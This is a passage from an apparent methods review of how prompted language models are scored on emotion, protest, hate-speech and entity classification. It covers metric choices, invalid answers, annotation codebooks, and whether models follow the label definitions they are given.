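Ben Khalifa and colleagues prompted four models without examples and published an F1 for every class. The table below combines their MELD scores with the test set's class counts from Poria and colleagues. Weighting the class scores by these counts reproduces all four published weighted F1 scores. The column for a model that always answers "neutral" is calculated from the counts alone.

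| Class | Test lines | Always "neutral" | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Joy | 402 | 0 | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.544 | 0.000 |
| Anger | 345 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.429 | 0.528 |
| Surprise | 281 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.539 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Sadness | 208 | 0 | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.471 |
| Disgust | 68 | 0 | 0.398 | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.389 |
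| Fear | 50 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| **Weighted F1** | | 0.313 | 0.628 | 0.606 | 0.564 | 0.529 |
| **Macro-F1** | | 0.093 | 0.520 | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.369 |

Answering "neutral" every time is right on 1,256 of 2,610 lines, an accuracy of 0.48. The F1 for neutral is then 2 × 1,256 / (2,610 + 1,256) = 0.650, and the F1 for every other class is 0. Multiplying 0.650 by neutral's share of the lines gives a weighted F1 of 0.31, while dividing it by the seven classes gives a macro-F1 of 0.09. A model that can't tell emotions apart can therefore get half of LLaMA-70B's weighted F1 this way, but less than a fifth of its macro-F1.

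Improving the F1 for neutral raises weighted F1 25 times as much as improving the F1 for fear by the same amount. If LLaMA-70B had never recognised fear or disgust but had done just as well on everything else, its weighted F1 would have been only 1.7 points lower (a point is 0.01) and its macro-F1 10.4 points lower.

The size of the gap between prompted and tuned models depends on the metric. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports class scores for a system trained on MELD. Weighting these scores by the number of test examples in each class gives a weighted F1 of 0.698, which is 7.0 points above prompted LLaMA-70B. About 62% of that lead comes from the neutral class, where the trained system scores 0.813. On fear it scores 0.306, slightly below LLaMA-70B. Its lead in macro-F1 is only 4.4 points.

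The trained system may be better at detecting emotion, or it may have learned how strong the emotion in a line had to be before MELD's annotators chose a label other than neutral.

### DailyDialog, where the constant answer nearly wins

The effect is stronger in *DailyDialog* (2017), a dataset of everyday two-person conversations. *Emotional Conversation Generation with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2020) lists 6,321 neutral lines among the 7,740 in the test set, against 1,019 for happiness and 17 for fear. *DailyDialog* remarks in a footnote that such uneven counts might mean the usual six basic emotions were the wrong scheme for the dataset.

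| DailyDialog | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.769 | 0.410 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.746 | 0.396 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.734 | 0.128 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.724 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.633 | 0.323 |

With an accuracy of 0.82 and a weighted F1 of 0.73, the constant answer beats two of the four prompted models and comes within 4 points of the best. Its F1 for neutral, 0.899, is higher than any of theirs. All four models pick up emotions that the constant answer misses, as their macro-F1 scores show, but they also find emotion in many lines that the annotators left as neutral, which lowers their weighted F1. The way the metric treats "neutral" doesn't explain why some models give that answer more readily than others.

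Ben Khalifa and colleagues suggest that MELD and DailyDialog contain clearer emotional categories than EmoryNLP, where weighted F1 is much lower. For DailyDialog, the weighted scores don't support this, since a model could get 0.73 without using the conversations. LLaMA-70B's weighted F1 is 12 points higher on DailyDialog than on MELD, but its F1 is lower on every emotion except neutral. These lower scores don't prove that DailyDialog's emotions are harder to recognise, because when a class is very rare, a small rate of false alarms is enough to make its precision, and therefore its F1, very low.

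### A zero for joy

Qwen-32B's F1 for joy on MELD is 0.000, though it gets 0.560 for happiness on DailyDialog. Ben Khalifa and colleagues do not explain the zero, so we can only infer the reason from their table. A score of zero means that none of the model's answers on the 402 joyful lines counted as a correct "joy", though some of those lines must be easy and even Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.544.

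The most likely reason is that Qwen answered with another word, such as "happiness" or "happy", and the scorer did not match it to "joy". Researchers mix up these names too. *Mimicking the Thinking Process for Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2023) lists "happiness" instead of "joy" among MELD's labels.

Qwen's other scores fit this explanation. It does about as well as LLaMA-70B on neutral, sadness and surprise. If it had sorted the joyful lines into MELD's other categories, its precision on them should have been lower. A bug elsewhere in the scoring could produce the same pattern, and telling the two apart would require the raw answers.

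If Qwen's F1 for joy had been 0.56, as it was for happiness on DailyDialog, its weighted F1 would rise from 0.529 to about 0.616, because joy makes up 402 of the 2,610 lines (0.56 × 402 / 2,610 = 0.086). The other class scores would stay the same if the lost answers were synonyms for joy, because the scorer had not counted them towards any other emotion. Qwen would move from last place to second, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B.

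The borrowed figure of 0.56 need not be exact, because any F1 for joy above 0.23 would put Qwen ahead of Mistral, and any above 0.50 would put it ahead of GPT-OSS. The 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier therefore probably beat the 32-billion one on MELD because of one unmatched word.

### Averages over too many classes

The published macro-F1 scores also suggest that the models gave answers outside the label list. MELD and EmoryNLP each have seven classes, so macro-F1 should equal the sum of the seven class scores divided by seven, but it doesn't for six of these eight results.

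| Dataset | Model | Sum of class F1 | Divided by 7 | Published macro-F1 | Divisor that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | LLaMA-70B | 3.640 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 7 |
| MELD | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.473 | 0.496 | 0.434 | 8 |
| MELD | Mistral-7B | 2.946 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 7 |
| MELD | Qwen-32B | 2.949 | 0.421 | 0.369 | 8 |
| EmoryNLP | LLaMA-70B | 2.189 | 0.313 | 0.274 | 8 |
| EmoryNLP | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.281 | 0.326 | 0.228 | 10 |
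| EmoryNLP | Mistral-7B | 1.914 | 0.273 | 0.239 | 8 |
| EmoryNLP | Qwen-32B | 2.471 | 0.353 | 0.309 | 8 |

On DailyDialog, all four published values fit a divisor of seven. Ben Khalifa and colleagues do not comment on any of this. Probably some models gave one or more answers outside the list, and the scoring software treated each of them as an extra class with an F1 of zero.

By default, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages over every label that appears in either the reference labels or the model's answers. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) describe an example from their own work on money laundering. Their scorer was meant to average over eight laundering patterns but also included "none" whenever a model's answer mapped to it. They warn that the result is not a macro average over the eight patterns.

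Weighted F1 does not reveal the extra labels, because a label that no annotator used has nᵢ = 0 and therefore zero weight. The stray answers still count as misses for the correct class, but the weighted score does not distinguish them from other mistakes. Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so adding one extra label to the original seven multiplies the score by 7/8.

A single stray answer among thousands is enough to do this. GPT-OSS loses 6 points of macro-F1 on MELD this way, and the table doesn't show whether it gave one stray answer or a hundred. On EmoryNLP the extra labels also change the ranking: GPT-OSS comes last in the published macro-F1 but would come second if every model's score were averaged over the seven real classes. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the software the official list of labels and reporting separately how many answers fell outside it.

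### Scoring choices that make results incomparable

Because the constant answer does so well on DailyDialog, many researchers leave neutral out of the score there. *COSMIC* (2020), an emotion classifier that draws on common-sense knowledge, uses micro-F1 without neutral for DailyDialog and weighted F1 for MELD. *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT* (2023) follows the same practice for a prompted model. When micro-F1 covers every class, it equals accuracy. Without neutral it becomes

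2 Σ cᵢ / (Σ aᵢ + Σ nᵢ), summed over the other classes only.

Micro-F1 without the neutral class gives a model no credit for recognising a neutral line but still penalises it for labelling one happy, so a model that always answers "neutral" scores 0. Ben Khalifa and colleagues' table does not contain enough information to calculate this measure for their models, but it does allow a weighted F1 over the six emotions alone. Qwen-32B's score on DailyDialog then falls from 0.769 to 0.500. A trained system with a micro-F1 of 0.60 without neutral would look worse than Qwen's published 0.769, although the two numbers measure different things.

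Other researchers remove rare classes. Poria and colleagues retrained their text-and-audio baseline on MELD without fear and disgust, and its weighted F1 rose from 60.3 to 61.6 out of 100. They describe this as an improvement, but F1 fell on three of the five remaining classes, and on sadness it fell from 34.6 to 20.3. Leaving fear and disgust out of the original model's average would have given a score of about 62.7, so by that comparison the retrained model was worse overall on the remaining classes.

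*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) goes further and removes neutral, disgust and surprise before scoring. From one dataset, GoEmotions, it keeps only texts with a single remaining emotion. Removing neutral eliminates the decision between neutral and everything else, which accounts for most of the trained system's lead over LLaMA-70B on MELD. The scores are useful for comparing models within the study, but they aren't comparable to scores on the full list of emotions.

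Some researchers count answers that match no label as wrong, and others leave them out. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025), about 31.6% of a prompted GPT-OSS model's answers matched none of the ten categories, and the score excludes them. At that rate, an accuracy of 0.80 on the remaining answers would be about 0.55 over the whole test set if the unmatched answers counted as wrong.

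The comparison becomes uneven when only the prompted models can give invalid answers. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) excludes prompted models' invalid answers from F1, while its supervised models give a valid label for all 300 test examples. If the prompted models' invalid answers are mostly on hard cases, those models are scored on an easier set of examples than the supervised ones.

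The size of the effect varies widely. For models with many unreadable answers, *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) reports scores both with those answers counted as zero and with them excluded. On one task AffectGPT, a model built for emotion recognition, gave a readable answer only 17% of the time, and it scored 4.64 with the rest counted as zero and 27.38 with them excluded. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, excluding unreadable answers raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by only about three points and did not change which prompt scored higher in any comparison.

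Even a small share of invalid answers can change the ranking of models with close scores. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling, and counted invalid answers as wrong. The top three were Kimi-K3 with 75.6%, GLM-5.3 with 75.1% and Qwen3.8-Max with 74.8%. GLM almost always gave a valid answer, while the other two failed to do so on 5 to 6% of questions. If invalid answers are excluded, Qwen scores 79.6%, Kimi 79.5% and GLM 75.3%. The first ranking is more useful for judging how well a model works as it stands, and the second for judging how much it knows when it does answer.

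A scorer can also replace a missing answer with a default label. Nitarach and colleagues' scorer, for example, treated missing predictions as "benign". This can inflate the score when the default is a common class. If an evaluator replaced unreadable answers on MELD with "neutral", about 48% of them would count as correct, assuming they were spread evenly over the test set.

Opitz proves that weighted F1 can rise when a test set gains a text that the model mislabels, so removing such a text can lower the score. Suppose a test set has 11 joyful texts and 90 neutral ones, and a model labels 10 of the joyful texts correctly and calls everything else anger. Its weighted F1 is 0.104. Removing the one joyful text it got wrong lowers weighted F1 to 0.100, even though accuracy goes up. This can't happen when the set of texts is fixed, because changing a right answer to a wrong one always lowers weighted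 F1.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table at the start of this section. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two scores can differ by almost 0.5.

Two different formulas are both called macro-F1, and they can give very different scores. Suppose 999 of 1,000 texts belong to class A and one to class B, and a model answers A once, correctly, and B every other time. It labels only 2 of the 1,000 texts correctly. Averaging the two classes' F1 scores gives 0.002, while averaging precision and recall across the classes first, then computing F1 from those averages, gives 0.50. Opitz reviewed 42 papers describing recent competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.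 In one competition, a team developed its system without realising that the organisers used the other macro-F1 formula.

The test sets sometimes differ too. For EmoryNLP, *ERNetCL* (2023), a trained emotion classifier, uses 984 test lines, while Ben Khalifa and colleagues use 1,328. Such differences matter most when the class proportions change, because precision and F1 depend on them. Nitarach and colleagues calculated the F1 of a system that flags every transaction as money laundering. It scored 50.0% on a reduced test set in which a third of the transactions were illicit, but 0.25% on the full data, in which 0.12% were.

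## What is an annotation convention, and why does a label's name not convey it?

A metric scores a model against fixed reference labels, but a label is correct only relative to a codebook. Two datasets with different codebooks can give the same document different correct labels, and neither codebook is more accurate than the other. Halterman and Keith (2026) build their account of annotation on this fact in *What is a protest anyway?*, using the example of "protest", a category that several projects use to classify news reports.

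An analyst can define such a category in three ways. The simplest is to use only its name, as in the prompt "Is this a protest?" A dictionary definition adds a general meaning, for example "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent". A stipulated definition, written for one project, adds rules on what to count and what to leave out. If a project writes down its annotation conventions, it does so in the stipulated definition.

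### One sentence under four codebooks

Four projects have each set their own definition of protest, and the definitions differ on basic points. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) records political violence and demonstrations worldwide. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* cover political gatherings in the United States. CAMEO is a coding scheme used for several datasets in which software labels events from news reports. ACE was a research programme on extracting information from text.

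Halterman and Keith use the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" to show that a sentence's label depends on the codebook. They don't go through the four projects one by one, so the last column below shows the result of applying each project's rules to the sentence.

| Codebook | Violence by participants | Number of participants | Online events | The window-smashing sentence |
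|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Riots count | "A large number" | Probably excluded, since people must meet in a public area | A protest, if the group is large and is protesting or demanding something |
| ACLED | Excluded | Three or more | Excluded | Not a protest, but a riot if at least three people took part |
| CAMEO | Counts, in a subclass for violent protest and riots | No minimum | Not mentioned | A protest, in the riot subclass |
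| Crowd Counting Consortium | Property damage counts, but not events organised mainly to hurt people | No minimum | Included | "Direct action" if the group was making a political claim, otherwise not recorded |

ACLED labels the event a riot. The Crowd Counting Consortium never uses that label because it considers the term pejorative, and it gives anti-capitalists breaking windows at a Starbucks as an example of "direct action".

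The sentence alone does not always determine the label. Suppose the full article described a dozen anti-capitalists at an American coffee shop. The event would be a riot under ACLED, a protest under CAMEO and direct action under the Crowd Counting Consortium's scheme. Under ACE's definition, the label would still depend on whether a dozen people are "a large number", which the definition does not specify.

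A model given only the word "protest" has to settle all of this without help. Human annotators in the same position tend to ask questions, such as whether labour strikes count, and the analyst then has to write a rule. (ACE counts strikes, while ACLED excludes them unless a demonstration accompanies them.) A language model instead returns a plausible label, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently. They note that a well-known 2024 evaluation by Ziems and colleagues on 25 social-science benchmarks largely left class definitions out of its prompts.

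### Why a better model does not complete the definition

Halterman and Keith divide annotation errors into two kinds. A conceptualization error comes from an incomplete definition. If an analyst wants to study peaceful protests but the codebook doesn't say to exclude violence, an annotator who follows it perfectly will still label some riots as protests. A scoring error comes from misapplying a complete definition, such as labelling a riot as a protest when the codebook excludes violence.

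A more accurate model makes fewer scoring errors, but the conceptualization errors remain. In Halterman and Keith's simulation, about 14.4% of the events are peaceful protests, and another 5% are violent events that the analyst wants to exclude. Any annotator or model that perfectly applies a codebook with no mention of violence would label both groups as protests, 19.4% in all. Measured against the analyst's intended labels, accuracy would be 95% and recall would be perfect, but precision would be 14.4/19.4 = 0.74, so the F1 for "protest" would be 0.85.

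Checking a sample by hand does not solve the problem either. Social scientists often use a model to label a large collection of N documents, have experts label n of them, and use the experts' labels to correct the model's estimate of how common a category is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ).

Here f is the model's label and Y is the expert's, and each is 1 for a protest and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the model's average error on the documents that the experts labelled. If the experts also worked from the incomplete codebook, the corrected estimate centres on 19.4% instead of the 14.4% that the analyst wanted to measure.

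Halterman and Keith ran their simulation on a harder problem, estimating the effect of peaceful protests on an outcome where violent events have the opposite effect. As they reduced the model's error rate from 20% to zero, the estimates became less scattered, but with the incomplete codebook they stayed biased. The simulation uses no real text or language model, so it demonstrates the logic of the argument but can't show how often real codebooks have such gaps.

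The argument assumes that a complete codebook gives every document exactly one correct label, which rules out purely subjective tasks and truly ambiguous documents. It also assumes that there is an expert who always finds that label. Both assumptions are more plausible for protests than for emotions in dialogue, where people who label the same lines often disagree.

It is also hard to tell when a codebook is complete. Halterman and Keith suggest checking whether it covers every aspect that specialists consider relevant, and whether two experts working separately with only the codebook agree almost perfectly. They concede that neither test is fully adequate.

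In a benchmark, unlike in this setting, the annotators may have followed a full set of rules that the prompt only partly includes. A better model could then score higher with the same short prompt, because it might have read the codebook during pretraining or might guess a convention from the other labels on the list. If "riot" is also an option, for instance, "protest" probably means a peaceful one. So the claim that a better model can't help is strictly true only of a model that takes its definition from the prompt alone.

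### How often do conventions explain a low score?

Šuppa and Kopčan tried to count this for the typed decision model Jev. They used a rule they had fixed beforehand to assign one main cause to each of the 34 test sets where Jev scored below the published method.

| Main cause | Test sets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation convention that the label's name does not state | 18 | The labels' meaning depends on the dataset's guidelines, Jev confuses labels that only a convention separates, or a question that states a convention recovers accuracy |
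| Very large or opaque label space | 4 | There are 100 or more options, and their names do not carry their meaning |
| Probabilities too coarse for the method | 1 | The method needs smaller probabilities than Jev's two decimals allow |
| Other or unclear | 11 | None of the above fits |

A language model drafted the causes, and one author checked them and kept the draft's choice for 27 of the 34. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.86. The kappa measures agreement between the draft and the author's corrected version, not between two people coding independently, who might well have agreed less.

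Šuppa and Kopčan also published a confidence rating for each cause. Of the 18 attributions to conventions, 5 have high confidence, 7 medium and 3 low. The other 3 are marked "author", apparently because the author had overruled the draft. Counting only those with high or medium confidence leaves 12 of 34. Conventions would still be the most common named cause, but only about as common as "other or unclear".

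The category also covers more than unstated conventions, because Jev's questions drew on each paper's own definitions and so sometimes stated the rule. In the dataset on the time order of news events, annotators were to choose a specific order if they were 80% confident that the writer intended it, and the label "vague" otherwise. The label's name doesn't convey that threshold, but Jev's question included it, and Jev still scored well below the published method. Šuppa and Kopčan count this test set among the 18. Any mistakes Jev made about the threshold were scoring errors in Halterman and Keith's terms, since it had the rule and misapplied it.

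On other test sets, the question did leave out a convention. Šuppa and Kopčan later picked eight tasks for their large convention gaps and used labelled examples to search for better questions. They ran the search three times per task, and 16 of the 24 resulting sets of questions stated a convention that the original question had not. The figure of 18 therefore mixes missing rules with rules that Jev had but did not apply, and the published coding does not separate them.

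### The case of "Incitement to Violence"

Šuppa and Kopčan's main example of a convention is the hate-speech label "Incitement to Violence", which Jev gave to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels. They think Jev applied the label in its literal sense, which is roughly the legal one. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which turns European Union law into a labelling task, defines inciting violence as prompting others to resolve to commit it.

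The dataset's definition is much wider and covers posts that promote in-group supremacy and hate groups. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the dataset, gives the example of a post that praises Hitler and promises that Germans will rise again, but doesn't call for an attack on anyone.

Even if all 85 of Jev's answers were correct, its recall would be 85/150 = 0.57 and its F1 for the category would be 2 × 85/(85 + 150) = 0.72. The true figures are probably lower.

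Jev may not have lacked the rule. The definition has been in print since 2021, and *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), whose classifier Jev replaced in this test, included the label definitions in its prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan report that they gave Jev the same information as that classifier, but in discussing this example they write that Jev receives only the label's name. If Jev did receive the definition, it followed the label's name instead, which is a different problem from lacking the rule.

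The definition isn't enough to label every post either. ElSherief and colleagues have a neighbouring category, "Inferiority Language", which they relate to claims that one's own group is superior. A post boasting of white power could plausibly belong to either category. They acknowledge that the categories can overlap, yet each post has a single label. When two categories fitted, the annotators must have had some way of choosing between them, but the published definitions don't include one.

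### Where does a disease's name begin and end?

Some conventions have nothing to do with what a category means. In entity annotation, a related task, annotators decide where each mention in a text begins and ends and give it a type, such as "disease". The phrase "breast and ovarian cancer" names two diseases, but only "ovarian cancer" appears as an unbroken name. An annotator could mark just those two words, or mark the whole phrase as one mention. The NCBI Disease corpus, a collection of medical abstracts, has a special type for such combined mentions. A model that can recognise both diseases could still mark the wrong stretch of text.

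The usual scoring penalises these differences heavily. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) counts an answer as correct only if the start, end and type all match. Suppose a text mentions ten diseases and a model finds them all, but includes an extra word in three. Each of those three counts as both a wrong answer and a missed disease, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. If any overlap were enough, they would all be 1. In their error analysis, Kim and colleagues use overlap to separate wrong boundaries from diseases the model missed altogether, which strict F1 does not distinguish.

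### Written rules, habits and inconsistency

If the codebook states a convention, an evaluator can copy it into the prompt, provided they use the right version. The Crowd Counting Consortium recorded labour strikes until April 2023 and then stopped, so its data from 2022 and 2024 follow different rules under the same name.

Other conventions exist only in annotators' practice. Crowd Counting Consortium coders mark whether an event's demands are left-wing, right-wing or neither. In unclear cases they should aim to be "consistent with past practice" and, when in doubt, consult the project's leaders. Outsiders can't see that advice. ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants on seven pilot batches of posts and resolved their disagreements after each one. What the assistants settled affected the labels, whether or not the published definitions include it. Halterman and Keith warn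 against relying on experts who keep the definition in their heads, because other experts may not be able to reproduce their labels.

An evaluator can sometimes reconstruct such a habit from the labels. Kim and colleagues had a language model annotate ten documents, compared its labels with the reference annotations and asked a model to explain the most common type of disagreement. In one case, the model had marked conditions in sentences that define a disease but not in lists of a patient's features, such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash". The annotators had marked them in both places. The procedure then added a rule based on this difference to the guidelines. A rule inferred from ten documents is only a guess at what the annotators were doing, and a model may not follow it even if the guess is right.

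Where annotators are simply inconsistent, there is no convention for a model to copy. After the seven pilot batches, the three research assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.61 on 150 posts. Halfway through the main work, it was 0.55 on another 150. Both values are well short of near-perfect agreement. The definitions may have been incomplete, or the assistants may have misapplied them, and the kappa values don't show which. Outside these checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the posts alone, so two very similar posts could get different labels depending on who labelled them.

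Disagreement between annotators isn't always random, though. In the student dialogues that Mim and colleagues studied, when the two annotators split between "understanding" and "getting it done", the same person nearly always chose "understanding". Each was probably following a fairly steady rule. An evaluator could write either rule into a prompt, but no single rule would reproduce both annotators' labels.

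## Do models follow the label definitions they are given?

A prompted model may score low because its prompt leaves out the annotators' rules. Adding the codebook to the prompt raises scores a great deal on some tasks but changes almost nothing on others, partly because models often rely on a label's name even when the prompt defines it. Jev may have done this with "Incitement to Violence".

### How much definitions add

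Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts, almost word for word. One defines when a chat message in an economic game contains a promise. The other two define how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in a set of coordination games. The table shows the percentage of messages for which OpenAI's GPT 5.4 matched the human label. The test includes only messages on which two annotators had agreed, which probably makes it easier.

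| Prompt | Promises | Reasoning level, voting game | Reasoning level, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description of the categories | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Full codebook without worked examples | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook with worked examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

With the complete codebooks, GPT 5.4 scored between 82% and 88%. GPT 5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 scored between 68% and 87% with the same prompts.

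The definitions helped most with strategic reasoning, where the labels are bare numbers and the model can learn what "2" means only from the codebook. For "promise", which is an ordinary word, the full definition added only one point, which is not statistically significant. The codebook's 21 worked examples then added another 14 points. Evidently, GPT 5.4 learned something about the annotators' idea of a promise from the labelled cases that it did not get from the written definition.

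Longer reasoning did not make up for a missing definition. Given only the one-line description of the voting-game levels, GPT 5.4 scored 11.5 points lower when it reasoned at length before answering. Adding more explanation of the same rules to the original codebooks had no significant effect on the model.

Results on entity annotation are similar. When Kim and colleagues added the original human guidelines to a minimal prompt, GPT-5's strict F1 on the NCBI Disease corpus rose from 0.46 to 0.73. On BC5CDR, another set of medical abstracts, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. The guidelines may have helped more on NCBI Disease because it has its own entity types, such as "Modifier" and "CompositeMention", whose names explain little, while BC5CDR asks for chemicals and diseases.

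Kim and colleagues' procedure for refining the guidelines infers new rules from ten labelled documents, and it typically added another 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini 2.5 Pro but on none for DeepSeek. Even with refined guidelines, GPT-5 scored 0.76 on NCBI Disease. A trained system has scored about 0.92 on the official test set, but Kim and colleagues used a different part of the corpus, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

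Definitions also matter more when the categories are finer. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on PLOVER, a scheme for recording who did what to whom in political news. Some of its rules are hard to guess. For example, if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is THREATEN. Carrying out the strike is labelled PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is labelled YIELD.

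With label names alone, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457 on the 15 categories. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and a richer codebook with examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. When He and colleagues scored the same answers only as cooperation or conflict, the whole codebook raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914.

The prompted models seem to have gained less from reading the codebook than its rules can offer. An earlier system, which two of the same researchers helped develop, scored 0.824 on the same 15 categories. Its developers rewrote the codebook's rules by hand as short statements. A language model judges which statements a text supports, and a decision tree then determines whether the action happened, was only promised or came to an end. The comparison is imperfect because the systems use different models, and the developers may have learned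 from the data while writing the statements.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared prompts that list only the label names with prompts that include a codebook. They used three political datasets and measured weighted F1 on the test sets.

| Texts | Mistral-7B, names only | Mistral-7B, codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, names only | Llama-3.3-70B, codebook |
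|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| US news reports of protests | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.652 |

Only the reports from Pakistan show a large gain. Their categories depend partly on who attacked whom and how, and a name such as "terrorism" leaves much of that unspecified. Neither model gained anything on protests, although the previous section showed how much projects differ in how they define a protest. Either the label names were enough for these texts, or the models did not apply what the definitions added.

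Ruckdeschel (2025), in *Just Read the Codebook!*, also found that a codebook can improve zero-shot results on two complex datasets, sometimes above few-shot results. But definitions can also lower scores. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. On a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding expert definitions lowered GPT-4 from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B from 0.57 to 0.32. On hate speech, the definitions raised GPT-4 from 0.33 to 0.36 and Mistral-7B from 0.01 to 0.12. The models had probably seen a lot of material on logical entailment in training, so the definitions had little to add there.

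These studies mostly add a whole codebook at once, but Šuppa and Kopčan isolated the sentences that state a convention. They took the 65 such sentences that their search for better questions had produced and added them to Jev's original questions. After calibration, the average score rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), compared with 14.4 points for the fully optimised questions.

Much of that larger gain may not come from stating rules. The search could also change the type of question, combine several questions and put labelled examples in the prompt, and it fitted a small statistical model to Jev's answers. In the reverse test, deleting the convention sentences from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points. That drop was not significant, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

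The small gain of 2.5 points is some evidence against the view that unstated conventions are the main cause of Jev's low scores. The conventions may have mattered less than Šuppa and Kopčan's coding of causes suggests, or Jev may not have applied them reliably once it had them.

### What happens when researchers swap the definitions?

A correct answer does not show whether a model used a label's definition or only its name, because both normally lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues separated the two with what they call a counterfactual audit.

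1. They start with a codebook in which every label has its own definition.
2. They move each definition to a different label without changing its wording. The definition of a rally might now stand under "march".
3. They give the model this altered codebook and a text that the annotators had labelled "rally".
4. They sort the answer. "March" matches the new definitions, and "rally" matches the original mapping. They count any other label on the list as "other" and anything else as invalid.

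They repeated this with ten random rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each dataset. The results are percentages for Mistral-7B without tuning or labelled examples. The last column shows how often a random guess among the labels would match the new definitions.

| Texts | Matched new definitions | Kept original mapping | Other label | Invalid | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
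| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

On protest events, 56% of Mistral's answers kept the original mapping and 11% matched the new one, slightly less than random guessing would produce. On the other two datasets, the share matching the new mapping was only a little above chance. Mistral therefore hardly ever followed the new definitions.

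The definitions did affect the model's answers, however, even though they did not determine them. On the reports from Pakistan, its weighted F1 was about 0.55 with the intact codebook. With the rearranged one, only 21% of its answers matched the original labels, and two-thirds fitted neither the original nor the rearranged mapping. The correct codebook had also helped most on this dataset.

The larger Llama-3.3-70B did somewhat better in a smaller test, with 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement. It matched the new definitions on 24.5% of documents for both protests and violence, but on none of the manifesto sentences. It still matched the original definitions about twice as often, on 57% of protest documents and 45% of violence documents. Size doesn't explain the pattern well, since the much smaller Llama-3-8B matched the new protest definitions on 28% of the same documents.

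A milder swap produced a clearer difference between the models. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of just two labels in the Pakistan dataset, "assassination" and "terrorism", which together cover about half of the reports. When scored against the swapped definitions, Mistral's weighted F1 fell to 0.245, from 0.548 with the original codebook, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell only from 0.704 to 0.562. Llama would probably have lost more if it had kept the old meanings throughout, so it must have followed the swapped definitions in many cases.

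Besides the zero-shot results, Mishra and colleagues found in the audit that tuning models on a dataset's labels made them keep the original mapping more often, and that labelled examples could move answers towards a new mapping.

He and colleagues ran similar tests on PLOVER. When the definitions were put under the wrong label names, weighted F1 by the new mapping was between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the type of prompt. This test is harder to interpret because the prompts still used some original label names in the instructions and in parts of the definitions, so a model could not have followed everything in them.

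Replacing the names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 gave a more informative result. With short definitions, the models still scored 0.566, against 0.152 for a prompt with labelled examples but without the full definitions. Small models can evidently use definitions when the label names are uninformative, but they tend to stop using them when a familiar name is available.

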